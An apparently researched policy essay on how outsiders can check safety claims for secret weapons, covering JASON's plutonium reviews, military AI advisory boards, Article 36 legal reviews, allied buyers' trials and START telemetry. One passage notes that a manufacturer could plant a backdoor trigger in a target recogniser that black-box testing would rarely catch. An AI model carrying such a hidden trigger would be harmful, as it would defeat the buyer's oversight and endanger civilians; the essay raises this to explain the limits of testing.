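JASON is a group of scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the American government on secret technical questions since 1960. In the defence act for fiscal 2005, Congress required JASON to review how long the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, called *pits*, would last. Plutonium is radioactive and slowly damages itself as it decays, so at some age a weapon might stop working properly. The weapons laboratories had put the minimum lifetime of most pits at 85 years. JASON reviewed the laboratories' work and concluded in 2006 that most types would last at least 100 years, and that the others had clear remedies, either proposed or already under way.

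The unclassified version gave that figure, so anyone could compare it with the age of the stockpile. The group only reviewed other people's measurements, but its finding had a large effect. Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal* credits the finding with reducing pressure to resume large-scale pit production, and an American Physical Society newsletter said it cast doubt on the need for a new warhead.

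Later reviews were less helpful to outsiders. A Senate subcommittee asked for an update, but its staff, JASON and NNSA, the agency that looks after the warheads, agreed that the request was too big for one summer. NNSA divided it in two. The first part became a two-page letter in 2019, which urged the government to re-establish pit production "expeditiously". *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) recounts how NNSA then used the letter to help justify its production plans.

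Congress eventually ordered the full study, and JASON finished it in March 2026. On 7 August, NNSA released a two-page unclassified summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), and withheld the rest. The summary reports that pits are ageing slowly and that the changes seen so far do not call present performance into question. It also recommends building the capacity to produce new pits, in case problems appear later. It gives no lifetime in years for any weapon, so supporters and opponents of the production plan can both cite it.

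NNSA has a legitimate reason to withhold a figure for each warhead, since it might show an adversary which ones are closest to developing problems. But the agency also wants to build a pit factory in South Carolina, at a working estimate of $25 billion, and "ageing slowly" is an inconvenient finding for an agency with that plan. Nothing suggests that anyone at NNSA changed the scientists' words, but the agency did control when the public saw them. Even the unclassified summary carried a label restricting it to NNSA and its contractors.

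Actual editing would do more harm. Suppose a strict board writes an honest report, but the holder rewords the public summary so that half of all rejections read like approvals. Outsiders would then see an apparent approval for 55% of unsafe systems. An apparent approval would raise their estimate only to about 81%, so they would lose almost all the benefit of the board's care.

A board can prevent much of this by writing the public summary itself. Security officers could delete sentences from it but not rewrite them, and the members could state publicly whether the deletions had changed the overall impression. A deadline for release would also help. The Defense Science Board's task force finished in June 2004, but its public summary is dated January 2005, and that month's *DSB Newsletter* (2005) still listed the final report as awaiting approval for release.

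If no authorised summary is released, the public may get leaks instead. Bush and the chairman of the advisory board had told people not to discuss the Team B exercise with the press, but details came out in what the senators called a garbled and one-sided form.

### Existing boards and military AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to offer "scrutiny and challenge". A senior civil servant from the ministry chairs the panel, which cannot make decisions. Its membership is fairly balanced and has included an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems, academics, and the head of Article 36, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. In its first years the panel worked largely out of public view. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) shows from released documents that independent members repeatedly asked for openness while the ministry refused to publish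 the minutes.

The Ministry of Defence has since published its *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), which cover a 90-minute meeting that December, the panel's first since February. Officials had not yet decided who would chair the panel in future. The members gave sensible advice on updating the ministry's AI policy, including that commanders need ways to disagree with a machine's recommendation, and they asked to meet more often. The minutes record no test results for any named system, so an outsider cannot use the panel to check a safety claim.

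It may no longer exist. According to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026), the ministry has replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The ministry doesn't seem to have announced what evidence the new group will see. Britain has a model of its own in the Nuclear Research Advisory Council. According to a 2026 statement to the UK Parliament, the council's outside experts advise the officials in charge of Britain's warheads.

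The War Department (2026) announced in January that Secretary Hegseth had approved merging the US Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board into a new Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The Defense Innovation Board had proposed the AI ethics principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. By May, Hegseth had approved all 33 appointments to the new board. The department says the board will replace "competing recommendations" with fast, coherent guidance. That may suit someone choosing which technology to buy, but after Team B the senators asked for competing assessments and open statements of disagreement.

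The new board could still appoint a task force like the one on Patriot, and its members may well do honest work. But the Secretary who chooses them also wants AI fielded quickly. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy, published the same month as the merger, does not mention the 2020 ethics principles. The Pentagon's AI office has also moved under its chief technology officer, according to that officer's testimony to a House subcommittee (Michael, 2026, *On Science and Technology Posture*).

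Reuters reported in December 2026 that six of the largest AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The auditors will probably not examine military uses unless those standards require it. A company can give auditors access to its own models and records, but not to a classified network where an armed force has combined the model with the force's own data and weapons. The six companies also do not include the makers of Patriot, the HX-2 and the Virtus.

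No government appears to have given a cleared outside board the job of checking how often a military AI system fails. The Pentagon's own test office comes closest in its access to evidence, but its director serves under the Secretary. Sweden's standing delegation reviews whether new weapons are lawful rather than how often they fail.

### Letting a board run its own tests

A board for AI weapons could run its own tests, which the older boards mostly could not do. The Drell panel could not burn a few hundred warheads to test their safety, and JASON depended on the laboratories' measurements. Running a target recogniser on another 10,000 images takes a computer and perhaps an afternoon. The members could collect their own pictures of buses, tractors and pickup trucks, keep them from the manufacturer, and use them to test the version of the software that the army uses.

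After testing the software on recorded images, the board's reviewers could publish how many civilian vehicles they had shown it and how many it had wrongly flagged, without revealing which images caused the errors. If it flagged none of 3,000 suitably varied vehicles, that would support an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate of wrong flags for similar recorded images. The result would not cover use by a tired crew or attempts by an enemy to deceive the software with paint, so the board would also need the power to request some test flights.

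Such a board would also need to work much faster than its predecessors. JASON's scientists could wait 13 years between reports on plutonium because plutonium, unlike software, isn't updated. The Pentagon wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their release, but the British panel met only twice in 2025. A board with a permanent staff might be able to test the most important updates, but it would have to skip others. It could at least keep a public list of the versions it had reviewed, so that nobody mistook its approval of one version for approval of the next.

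## Legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36

Most states, more than 170 of them, have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of the protocol requires them to check their new weapons against international law. Each state conducts its own check, called a *legal review*, and governments often cite these reviews when someone questions what they are buying. According to the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), politicians, the public and allies "can be assured that UK weapons are lawful". But a lawful weapon may still hit the wrong target fairly often, and almost nobody outside the government gets to read the review.

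### What the article requires

A party to Additional Protocol I must determine whether using a new weapon "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the protocol or by any other international law that binds it. The duty covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of the weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that a ministry should therefore already be thinking about the law when it pays a university to explore an idea, although a review at that stage can be fairly light. A state that buys a weapon must also do its own review, whatever the seller says.

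Article 36 applies to "means" and "methods" of warfare as well as weapons. A means is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan puts Israel's Gospel and Lavender in this category because they help people choose targets. On that reading, Article 36 covers targeting software that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons probably leaves out. But Article 36 does not bind Israel or the United States, because neither has joined the protocol, and US policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems.

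A treaty rule can bind states outside the treaty if it has become *customary law*, which forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as a legal duty. Buchan finds it difficult to settle whether Article 36 has become customary law. Most states have joined the protocol, and an 1868 declaration on exploding bullets contained a similar duty, but few of the parties seem to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel are the only non-parties known to conduct them, and neither accepts that it has to. The United States has expressly said that it does not regard the article as customary law.

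Buchan thinks that the general duty to "respect and to ensure respect" for the laws of war, which binds every state, still requires some review before a weapon reaches the battlefield. That duty is narrower than Article 36 because it doesn't require early reviews or cover other branches of law, such as human rights. Settling whether Article 36 is customary law would change little for outsiders, since a customary duty would not provide for inspections.

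### Lawful weapons and safe ones

A safety claim is about how often a system fails, whereas legal reviewers decide whether there are lawful ways to use the weapon and which uses to rule out. A weapon is not unlawful just because someone could use it unlawfully, as a soldier could use a rifle to commit murder.

The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), by the Australian military lawyer Colonel Damian Copeland, describes the traditional method of legal review, in which the reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use. Commanders decide later whether a particular attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians, avoids excessive harm and takes proper precautions. This works reasonably well for a rifle, which does not pick its own targets. With an autonomous weapon, the software does part of the commander's job, so a review that ignores targeting leaves out the main risk.

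Some reviewers do not usually assess reliability. In the Netherlands, the defence ministry considers it when choosing what to buy, according to the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), which describes the procedures of nine countries. The Dutch explain that the safety of personnel is paramount and budgets are tight. Those are good reasons to avoid a gun that jams, but they have little to do with how often a drone misidentifies a civilian vehicle as a military one.

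A weapon's safety bears on its legality through the ban on indiscriminate weapons, which are those that cannot be directed at a specific military target or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies this ban to software in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It argues that users must be able to predict what a weapon will hit in order to direct it. If nobody can understand, predict or explain what the software will do, using it is "tantamount to blind firing", and the weapon is unlawful by nature. The ICRC is particularly worried about systems that continue learning during an attack.

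It also doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm from probabilities alone. This seems too strong. Artillery shells also land according to a probability distribution, and gunners accept this because they have measured the spread and expect it to stay much the same. The better objection to the software is that a rate measured on the test range may not hold in battle.

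None of these rules specifies what error rate makes a weapon indiscriminate. The target recogniser described earlier was wrong in 1% of its flags on a battlefield full of armour and in half of them in a town. If it could fire by itself, a reviewer might approve it for the battlefield and forbid it in the town, which the words "in some or all circumstances" allow. The reviewer would need the false-alarm rate and the share of military objects in each place, the same evidence that a safety claim needs.

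Governments can set numerical limits for weapons. A 2008 Pentagon policy required that, after 2018, American forces use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The law did not require this limit, and the Pentagon dropped the deadline in 2017.

### How a review works

Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects and engages targets by itself. A thorough review of it would go roughly like this:

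1. The reviewer defines the weapon and its expected use, including where the army will send the vehicle and what it will shoot at. The people who want the weapon usually supply this description, and a narrow one is easier to approve.
2. The reviewer collects technical evidence. Germany asks for a full technical description covering the weapon's actual effects, its reliability and any remaining risks. Much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer, though Belgian and British reviewers can arrange tests of their own.
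3. The reviewer checks for a specific ban, such as the one on blinding lasers.
4. If there is none, the reviewer applies the general bans on indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.
5. For an autonomous weapon, Copeland would add a "functional review" of whether the software can follow the targeting rules. Testers would run it through realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations.
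6. The reviewer sets conditions. In Buchan's example, the vehicle tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Commanders would receive a checklist that keeps it out of the second situation.
7. The reviewer, or a minister acting on the reviewer's advice, approves the weapon, approves it with conditions or rejects it.

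The conditions a review attaches to a weapon matter more than whether the weapon is approved. By 2017, the Dutch commission had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. Not every reviewer can impose them, however. An American military lawyer can advise that a weapon needs special training or rules but, acting alone, generally cannot attach conditions to its use.

### State practice

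Fewer than 20 countries are known to review their new weapons. Buchan takes this figure from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), so the number may have grown. Some states may also conduct reviews without disclosing them. Buchan still concludes that many of the 170 parties are probably breaking the rule, because the gap is so wide.

The states that do review their weapons organise the work quite differently. Boulanin and Verbruggen's descriptions, based on questionnaires that the governments answered, date from 2017:

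| State | Who reviews | Effect | Who can read the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A steering group in the defence ministry | Binding unless overruled | Officials decide case by case |
| Netherlands | A commission of defence officials, then the minister | Binding | Government employees who need to know |
| New Zealand | The head of the military's legal services | Binding | Defence staff; the public may request official information |
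| Sweden | A delegation outside the government | Advisory | Anyone may request unclassified documents |
| United States | Lawyers for the service buying the weapon | Legal opinion | Generally the office that wrote it |

Sweden's delegation, which dates from 1974, is the most independent of the nine. It is not part of the government, though the government chooses its members, and the armed forces must report all their weapon projects to it. Its members include technical experts from the agency that buys Sweden's weapons. The delegation relies on documents from the authority that requested the review, but it can ask for more if the test results look unscientific. Like the panel that reviewed TRW's missile-defence software, it reaches its own conclusion using evidence supplied by others.

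Australia has gone further than most countries in explaining how it would review an autonomous weapon. Its April 2024 guide has a part for lawyers on the traditional steps and another on new technology, which includes the functional review. In March 2024, Copeland wrote that the armed forces would try out the functional review over the next 12 to 24 months, so the trial should be over by now.

### What outsiders can find out

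When diplomats were drafting the protocol in the 1970s, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons. The proposal did not win enough support, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), and Article 36 left the job to each state. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, points out that states have no duty to share their reviews and that there is no international oversight of the reviews or established standard for conducting them.

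Outsiders also cannot appeal the decisions. In Sweden, the authority that requested a review can appeal the delegation's decision to the government, so an army can contest a refusal, but a citizen cannot contest the approval of a drone they think is dangerous. New Zealand's procedure does not include an appeal for anyone.

An outsider who hears that a weapon has passed its legal review learns that, according to the holder, the weapon has at least one lawful use. The outsider usually doesn't know which version the lawyers examined, what evidence they had, or what conditions they attached to the approval. A weapon approved only for use at sea may therefore sound just as lawful as one approved for use in cities.

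Officials cannot publish every condition that a legal review places on a weapon's use, because some would help an enemy. If a vehicle must stay off rough ground in bad weather, for example, an enemy who knew this could work out when and where to attack. A condition that keeps a drone out of towns to protect civilians is safer to publish, although an enemy might respond by moving its troops into towns.

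Governments still point to these reviews when answering legislators. Australia's defence department cited Article 36 in a submission to a parliamentary committee, and a critic writing in The Strategist called the country's safeguards insufficient. The committee would have a better answer if it could learn the conditions, at least in private.

### The difficulties with AI

A lawyer reviewing a new bullet can ask a doctor what it does to the human body. A comparable answer about a neural network is harder to get because engineers often cannot explain why it gives a particular output. Buchan worries that if a system distinguishes civilians well in tests and nobody knows why, its success may be "more luck than judgement".

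This is too pessimistic about the tests themselves, since a bad system is unlikely to get through 3,000 varied trials by luck. But a reviewer who does not know why a system succeeded has little basis for assuming it will succeed in conditions the testers never tried. Buchan adds that the training data may be incomplete or biased, which makes those untested conditions more dangerous.

An enemy can also hack a system, or alter the appearance of a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. Reviewers assess expected use rather than every possible misuse, but they should still consider tricks like this, because trying to deceive an enemy's weapons is a normal part of war.

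Buchan puts the burden of proof on the technical experts, who must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to restrict it to defensive use, stable environments or direct human control, and reject it if those limits are impossible or inadequate. This is a sensible default because doubt counts against the weapon. But Article 36 doesn't specify how sure a reviewer must be. One lawyer might accept 300 trials without a failure and another might ask for 3,000, and outsiders would see the same approval from both.

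### A drone with a new model every month

An army might review a drone under Article 36 and then install a retrained recognition model every month, while the airframe, the warhead and the crew's orders stay the same.

Buchan argues that Article 36 requires another review only after a "material change", because the article is about new weapons. Turning software that defends a state's own network into software that attacks an enemy's would require another review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Australia's guide extends the review of autonomous weapons over their whole life. In Copeland's version of this approach, lawyers tell designers what the law requires, then determine whether the weapon is lawful, and then monitor it in service.

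Retraining the drone in a monthly update can change which vehicles it locks on to. Under Buchan's rule, the update might still look as routine as the lighter airframe, since the drone does the same job. The ICRC says that a state must conduct a new review if a change in how the system functions affects how it selects or engages targets, and Buchan might well agree that such a change is material. But nobody knows whether an update has changed targeting in this way until someone tests it.

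That test has to be fairly large. Suppose the approved version wrongly flags 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 and an update doubles the rate. On 3,000 test images of civilian vehicles, the old version would make about three mistakes and the new one about six. If the testers refer the update to the lawyers only for seven or more mistakes, they will rarely raise a false alarm, but they will miss the doubling about 61% of the time. With 30,000 images, the versions would make about 30 and 60 mistakes, and the testers would nearly always notice the difference.

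Small changes can also add up. If each monthly update raises the error rate by 10%, no single update looks material, but after a year the rate is more than three times what the lawyers approved. The army can catch this by comparing every update with the version that passed the review rather than with last month's.

A full legal review of every update would in principle catch all of this, but one drone with monthly updates would need twelve reviews a year. Sweden's delegation was conducting two or three a year for the whole country. If each review took six weeks, the army would have replaced every version before the lawyers finished reviewing it. Lawyers who received a nearly identical file each month would probably also start to skim. Delay also puts soldiers at risk, particularly if the update is meant to defeat a new enemy decoy.

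The Australian approach doesn't have to work that way, since monitoring a weapon is less work than reviewing it from the beginning. It could be quite close to Buchan's. The first review would set a maximum error rate for stated conditions, and technical testers would check each update against it, using images the developers had never seen. The lawyers would review the drone again if an update exceeded the limit or if the army wanted to use it somewhere new. Without the monthly test, Buchan's rule is too weak, because it relies on the people who made the update to recognise that it matters.

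Neither approach works well for a drone that retrains itself during a mission, because there is no fixed version to test. The ICRC would probably consider such a drone unlawful. Armed forces already face a milder form of the problem with cyber weapons, whose code also changes. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Vestner and Borgesano, 2025) uses cyber weapons as a guide to when a learning system needs another review.

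### Sharing the procedure and keeping the result

Proposals for more openness mostly concern how states conduct reviews. In 2013, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for transparency in legal reviews of robotic weapons (Blanchard and Goussac, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). Britain brought fourteen states together in 2015 to compare their practice. In 2020, France suggested that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices jointly. Australia has since convened three expert meetings, and government officials presented their national practices at the latest one, in Geneva in March 2025 (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

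Goussac and Liivoja regard openness about procedure, even when the results stay secret, as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces suspicion without proving compliance. Knowing the procedure can help an outsider estimate how strict a reviewer is. If a state says that its reviewers belong to the purchasing department and never order tests, its approvals deserve less trust. States that are new to reviews can also copy a published procedure that works. But even an excellent published procedure doesn't show whether the government follows it.

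States could go a little further and publish yearly totals of approvals, conditional approvals and rejections, as the Pentagon could for its senior reviews. The Dutch have said that very few weapons pass without conditions, which is already a rough statistic of this kind. Rejection totals would need careful interpretation, however, because Dutch officials warn the requesting service early if a decision is likely to be negative, so that it can withdraw the request or propose another weapon. A strict reviewer who works this way might report no rejections, just as a lenient one would. Publishing the number of withdrawn requests as well would help to tell the two reviewers apart.

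Defenders of the present system reply, with some justification, that even a secret review restrains the state that conducts it. Like the Pentagon's senior review, a legal review leaves a record for later investigators, and the person who signed it may have to defend its conclusion after a massacre. Buchan also points out that a good review protects the state from responsibility for violations and its soldiers from prosecution, so the army has its own reasons to take the review seriously.

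Reviews sometimes change how forces use their weapons. Belgium's commission, for example, used studies of how non-lethal projectiles affect the human body to recommend guidelines for users, including safe firing distances. This benefited the people the projectiles were fired at, even if they had never heard of the commission.

Legal reviews restrain a government only if reviewers can reject a weapon and their superiors listen. Reviewers in Norway and Belgium only give advice, though Belgium says its armed forces usually follow it and Norway says it carries significant weight in practice. A government that badly wants a drone can overrule such advice or find a lawyer who interprets the rules more loosely, and the public would hear only that the weapon had passed its review.

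## Allies and buyers who depend on another state's tests

A government that buys a weapon abroad has to judge it mostly on evidence that belongs to someone else. The seller usually shows the buyer more than the public sees, such as a summary of the test results and a demonstration on a range. The full test records, the software and the training data normally stay with the manufacturer or the army that paid for them.

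An ally also faces more risk than most outsiders. Its partner's weapons can hit its own forces, as in 2003, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, and its government has to answer for any attack it carries out with imported equipment.

### Eight helicopters in storage

In 1995 Britain ordered 14 Chinook helicopters from the American manufacturer Boeing and had eight modified for its special forces. Those eight, the Mk3s, arrived in 2001 with modified cockpit electronics that the Ministry of Defence had chosen because they were cheaper. To certify the aircraft, the ministry needed to examine the *source code*, the software as programmers write it. The contract did not give Britain access to the code, and Boeing refused to provide it, according to Army Technology. *Ministry of Defence*, a June 2008 notice from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog,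 confirmed that Boeing had nevertheless met its obligations.

The ministry did not know that the software was dangerous, but it could not show that it was safe. Public Finance's *Chinook procurement slammed* (2008) reported that without this assurance the helicopters could fly only in a cloudless sky, and they went into storage instead.

A project to make the Mk3 Chinooks usable progressed slowly. In March 2007, with troops in Afghanistan short of helicopters, the ministry cancelled it and decided to convert the Mk3s to roughly the standard of its older Chinooks. It had not asked Boeing what this would cost, and the estimate later rose by 70%. The eight aircraft cost at least £422 million in total, or more than £52 million each.

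Leaving the helicopters on the ground carried risks too. UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) found that British troops had made more dangerous journeys by road as a result. Special forces flew older Chinooks with improvised night-flying equipment, which made the aircraft harder to fly.

The ministry answered the committee in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth* (2009). It promised not to sign contracts until it had either arranged access to essential source code or found another suitable way to assure safety. It would also count a refusal to give access against a supplier when comparing bids. The timing matters most, because a buyer has far more leverage before it signs than after eight helicopters have been built.

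A willing manufacturer may still need its own government's permission to share information. Britain has ordered 14 new extended-range Chinooks, and a government review flagged their certification as a risk because it depended on getting information from the United States in time. Defence minister Luke Pollard says the situation has improved and flight trials should take place in 2027, the UK Defence Journal reports.

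Source code would be much less useful to the buyer of an AI drone. Engineers can read conventional avionics software line by line, but a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and reading them doesn't show which vehicles it will confuse. A contract for such a drone should probably secure:

- the test records for the exact version delivered, including the failures
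- the right to run the software on images the buyer has chosen, even if the software stays inside a sealed computer
- notice of every update, and the right to keep the old version until the buyer has tested the new one
- prompt reports of faults that other customers discover

### The buyer's own legal review

A state bound by Article 36 cannot substitute the seller's legal review for its own. According to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006), the buyer should get all relevant data from the vendor and finish its own review before signing the contract. Britain does its own review even for equipment that another country's forces already use and have reviewed.

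Buchan gives two reasons for a separate review. A seller may make impressive claims about accuracy that turn out to be wrong, and the buyer may use the weapon in ways the seller never considered. For example, a seller might have reviewed a drone for attacking warships on the open sea, while the buyer wants to use it in a harbour full of fishing boats.

An ally or buyer may sometimes have no earlier review to rely on. The United States may not have reviewed software that only recommends targets, so a British or Australian lawyer could be the first to review an American product of this kind, even if it is already in use.

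A buyer that cannot inspect a system can ask for more data, run its own trials, restrict how its forces use the weapon, or refuse it. The ICRC's guide says reviewers should have the power to order tests, and that any restrictions should go into the rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may fire. Restrictions are useful when the data is poor. A navy that cannot find out how often a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank can still avoid that error by using the drone only on the open sea. More generally, a cautious buyer can permit only the uses it has tested.

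A buyer can easily refuse a system if another supplier sells something similar, but refusing is much harder for a small country with a hostile neighbour and only one realistic source of air defence.

A buyer can still use the seller's evidence. After the Chinook affair, Britain changed its airworthiness rules to take account of other nations' safety records. The foreign authority must have certified the aircraft's systems and shown that it is competent, and the British safety case must address any differences in where and how Britain will fly the aircraft. The same approach would suit AI weapons, since repeating thousands of trials in every country that buys a drone would be wasteful.

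### What a buyer can learn from its own trials

In a *black-box* trial, the testers choose what the system encounters and record what it does, without seeing how it works. Even a small trial can disprove a strong claim. In October 2025, Stark's Virtus drone failed to score a legitimate hit in four strike attempts, two watched by British forces in Kenya and two by German forces in Germany (DroneXL, 2026). If the drone's hit rate in those conditions were 90% and the attempts were independent, it would miss all four in about one of every 10,000 such trials.

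The attempts may not have been independent. The Jerusalem Post reports battery trouble in both countries, so one fault could explain more than one miss. The buyer would still want to know about such a fault in the weapon.

Two months later General Breuer announced his figure of more than 90% for the same model. Stark may have fixed the drone, the later tests may have been easier, or both. Versions also differ between customers, according to a source cited in Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. The system in Ukraine uses one drone to find the target and another to strike it, the source said, while Stark was still adapting the British and German versions. So a British officer could not assume that results from Ukraine applied to the drone in Kenya.

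Trials are also useful for comparing products. Stark's rival Helsing flew at both events and scored five hits at the British one and 17 at the German one, according to Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)*. Even if the targets were unrealistically easy, they were presumably about equally easy for both companies.

A buyer can check a long test record without repeating all of it. Suppose the seller reports results for 3,000 recorded images. The buyer picks 100 at random, runs the sealed software on them and compares the answers with the seller's. If the seller misreported 5% of the results, the sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the seller misreported only 1%, the chance falls to about 63%, so the buyer might want to check more images.

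This doesn't show whether the seller's images resemble the places where the buyer expects to fight. To find out, the buyer needs pictures of its own roads and vehicles. If the seller reports that the software wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles, it should wrongly flag about three out of 300 local ones. Nine mistakes would be a strong sign that the 1% rate does not apply there, because at that rate the chance of nine or more is below 1 in 200.

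Black-box trials are poor at finding rare triggers. If a recogniser goes wrong only on a marking that appears in 1 image in a million, a test on 3,000 ordinary images has about a 0.3% chance of including it. Such a trigger could arise by accident in training, or someone at the manufacturer could plant it as a *backdoor*, a hidden way to make the system misbehave. More trials would hardly help; the buyer would have to know how the manufacturer trained the model and who had access to it, and a sealed product is designed to protect that information.

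### NATO's unfinished standard

NATO's members have agreed on six principles for using AI responsibly, including reliability and lawfulness, and set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put them into practice. In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard that would help companies and institutions show that their AI projects complied with international law and the alliance's values. NATO expected to finish the standard by the end of that year (NATO 2023), but does not appear to have announced that it did. According to Callahan, a common framework for testing was still an aim when the alliance revised its AI strategy in July 2024. NATO also has a network of test centres, created as part of a programme for start-ups.

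Even a finished certificate might not help much in verifying a safety claim, because a company could satisfy a reliability principle by showing that it has a sensible testing process. The certificate would not have to include the product's failure rate.

NATO has more specific standards for some other parts of a weapon. DroneXL notes that the fuze in Gambit, a newer Stark drone, complies with one of them. An ally buying Gambit therefore has a common standard for the part that sets off the explosive, but apparently none for the software that recognises targets.

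### Shared models and shared tests in AUKUS

Australia, Britain and the United States have gone further with joint trials under AUKUS, their 2021 defence pact. In April 2023 they flew drones over England with AI models they had developed together, swapped models between one another's aircraft and retrained some of them in flight, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2023). In later trials, they used AI on air, land and sea vehicles to disrupt a simulated amphibious landing in Australia.

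A partner that takes part in such trials sees the results for itself, including the failures, so it is much better informed than a customer at a sales demonstration. But sharing components makes testing harder. Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official, told GPS World that the three countries could now use any combination of their datasets, models, algorithms and platforms. With just one dataset, one model and one aircraft from each country, there are 27 combinations, and good results for one do not guarantee good results for the others.

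The partners also want to work fast. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*, Sablon said they were aiming for a system that could collect data, train a model, test it and adapt to an unexpected threat in less than ten hours. Even if testers had all ten hours, they would need to run five trials a minute, without a single failure, to support a maximum failure rate of 1 in 1,000. They could do that with recorded images but not with aircraft.

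The trials continued in March 2026, when the three countries tested drones and data-sharing on Salisbury Plain in England. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes as they look ahead* (2026) promised a "baseline for using autonomous kit". The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, credits the governments with working to align their export controls and certification settings, but also reports complaints that this part of AUKUS is a "solution in search of a problem".

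None of this publicly commits one partner to give another its test records. The wider Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which adds Canada and New Zealand, also appears not to have published an agreement on sharing test evidence for military AI. The partners may well share a good deal in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether an Australian officer receives the full list of failures or only selected results.

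### What an ally's approval tells everyone else

Defenders of a secret weapon sometimes point out that allies have bought it, which is a reasonable argument up to a point. An ally has its own experts and better access than the public, and it would be foolish to give its soldiers a weapon that might kill them. Britain's refusal to fly the Mk3s during a war, despite the great expense and the fury of MPs, also suggests that a buyer's safety rules can withstand a lot of pressure.

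But the same ministry kept using the night-flying package on its older Chinooks, although the command that operated them rated it a key safety risk. The ministry explained that the package let crews fly important missions they would not otherwise attempt. Keeping it may have been the right decision, but it shows that a buyer can accept equipment it considers risky, so a purchase means only that the buyer thought the benefits were worth the risk.

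A buyer may have reasons other than test results to approve a purchase. DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025) reported that, days after the Virtus failures, Germany was planning to award Stark, Helsing and Rheinmetall about €300 million each. All three companies are German, and Germany wanted the drones for a new brigade in Lithuania. The later tests and the Bundestag's spending caps make the eventual purchase look more careful, but the early plan shows that bad results did not deter the ministry. A government that buys from a powerful ally may also depend on it for spare parts, software updates and protection, and will probably complain in private, if at all.

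The ally's interests also overlap only partly with other people's. It has strong reason to check whether a weapon attacks friendly troops, but less reason to check how often it hits civilians in a country where the ally never expects to fight. Allied approval is therefore better evidence about friendly fire than about civilian deaths, and a rival state will discount it on both.

As with review boards, approvals from six countries may give an outsider little more evidence than one approval if all six relied on the same manufacturer's report. The outsider learns much more if two of the countries ran their own trials before approving the system.

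The buyer often cannot explain its decision, because governments that share secret information normally forbid the recipient to pass it on without permission. If the contract allows, the buyer should be able to discuss its own trials more easily. It could say which version it tested, how many trials it ran before signing, and whether it relied on the seller's figures for everything else.

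## How arms-control inspectors have checked secret weapons

A rival usually has more reason than an ally to doubt what an armed force says about its weapons, and less chance of seeing the evidence. But the United States and the Soviet Union let each other record their missile tests, put radiation detectors next to their missiles and measure their nuclear explosions. The inspectors usually learned only a few narrow facts, though, and these seldom concerned safety.

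### Missile-test recordings under START

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited long-range nuclear missiles and their *throw-weight*, roughly the load a missile can carry towards its targets. Under the treaty, each missile counted as carrying a set number of warheads, depending on its type. Each side therefore wanted to check that the other's missiles carried no more weight and released no more warheads than declared.

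Telemetry from test flights, which includes measurements of the missile's acceleration, helped them do this. As the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains, an earlier treaty had banned coding telemetry if that would impede verification, but left the testing country to decide which data this covered. START banned coding on almost all flights. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, a copy of the official commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the exchange:

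1. The missile broadcast its measurements during the flight, and the other side could record them with its own receivers.
2. Within 50 days, the testing side handed over tapes of all the telemetry, identifying any gaps and explaining them where possible.
3. It also supplied a key to the signal, the conversion factors for the measurements that showed acceleration and warhead releases, and its own calculation of the missile's acceleration.
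4. If the tapes were incomplete or unreadable, the receiving side had 45 days to complain. The testing side then had 30 days to explain or send new copies, and either could take an unresolved dispute to a joint commission.

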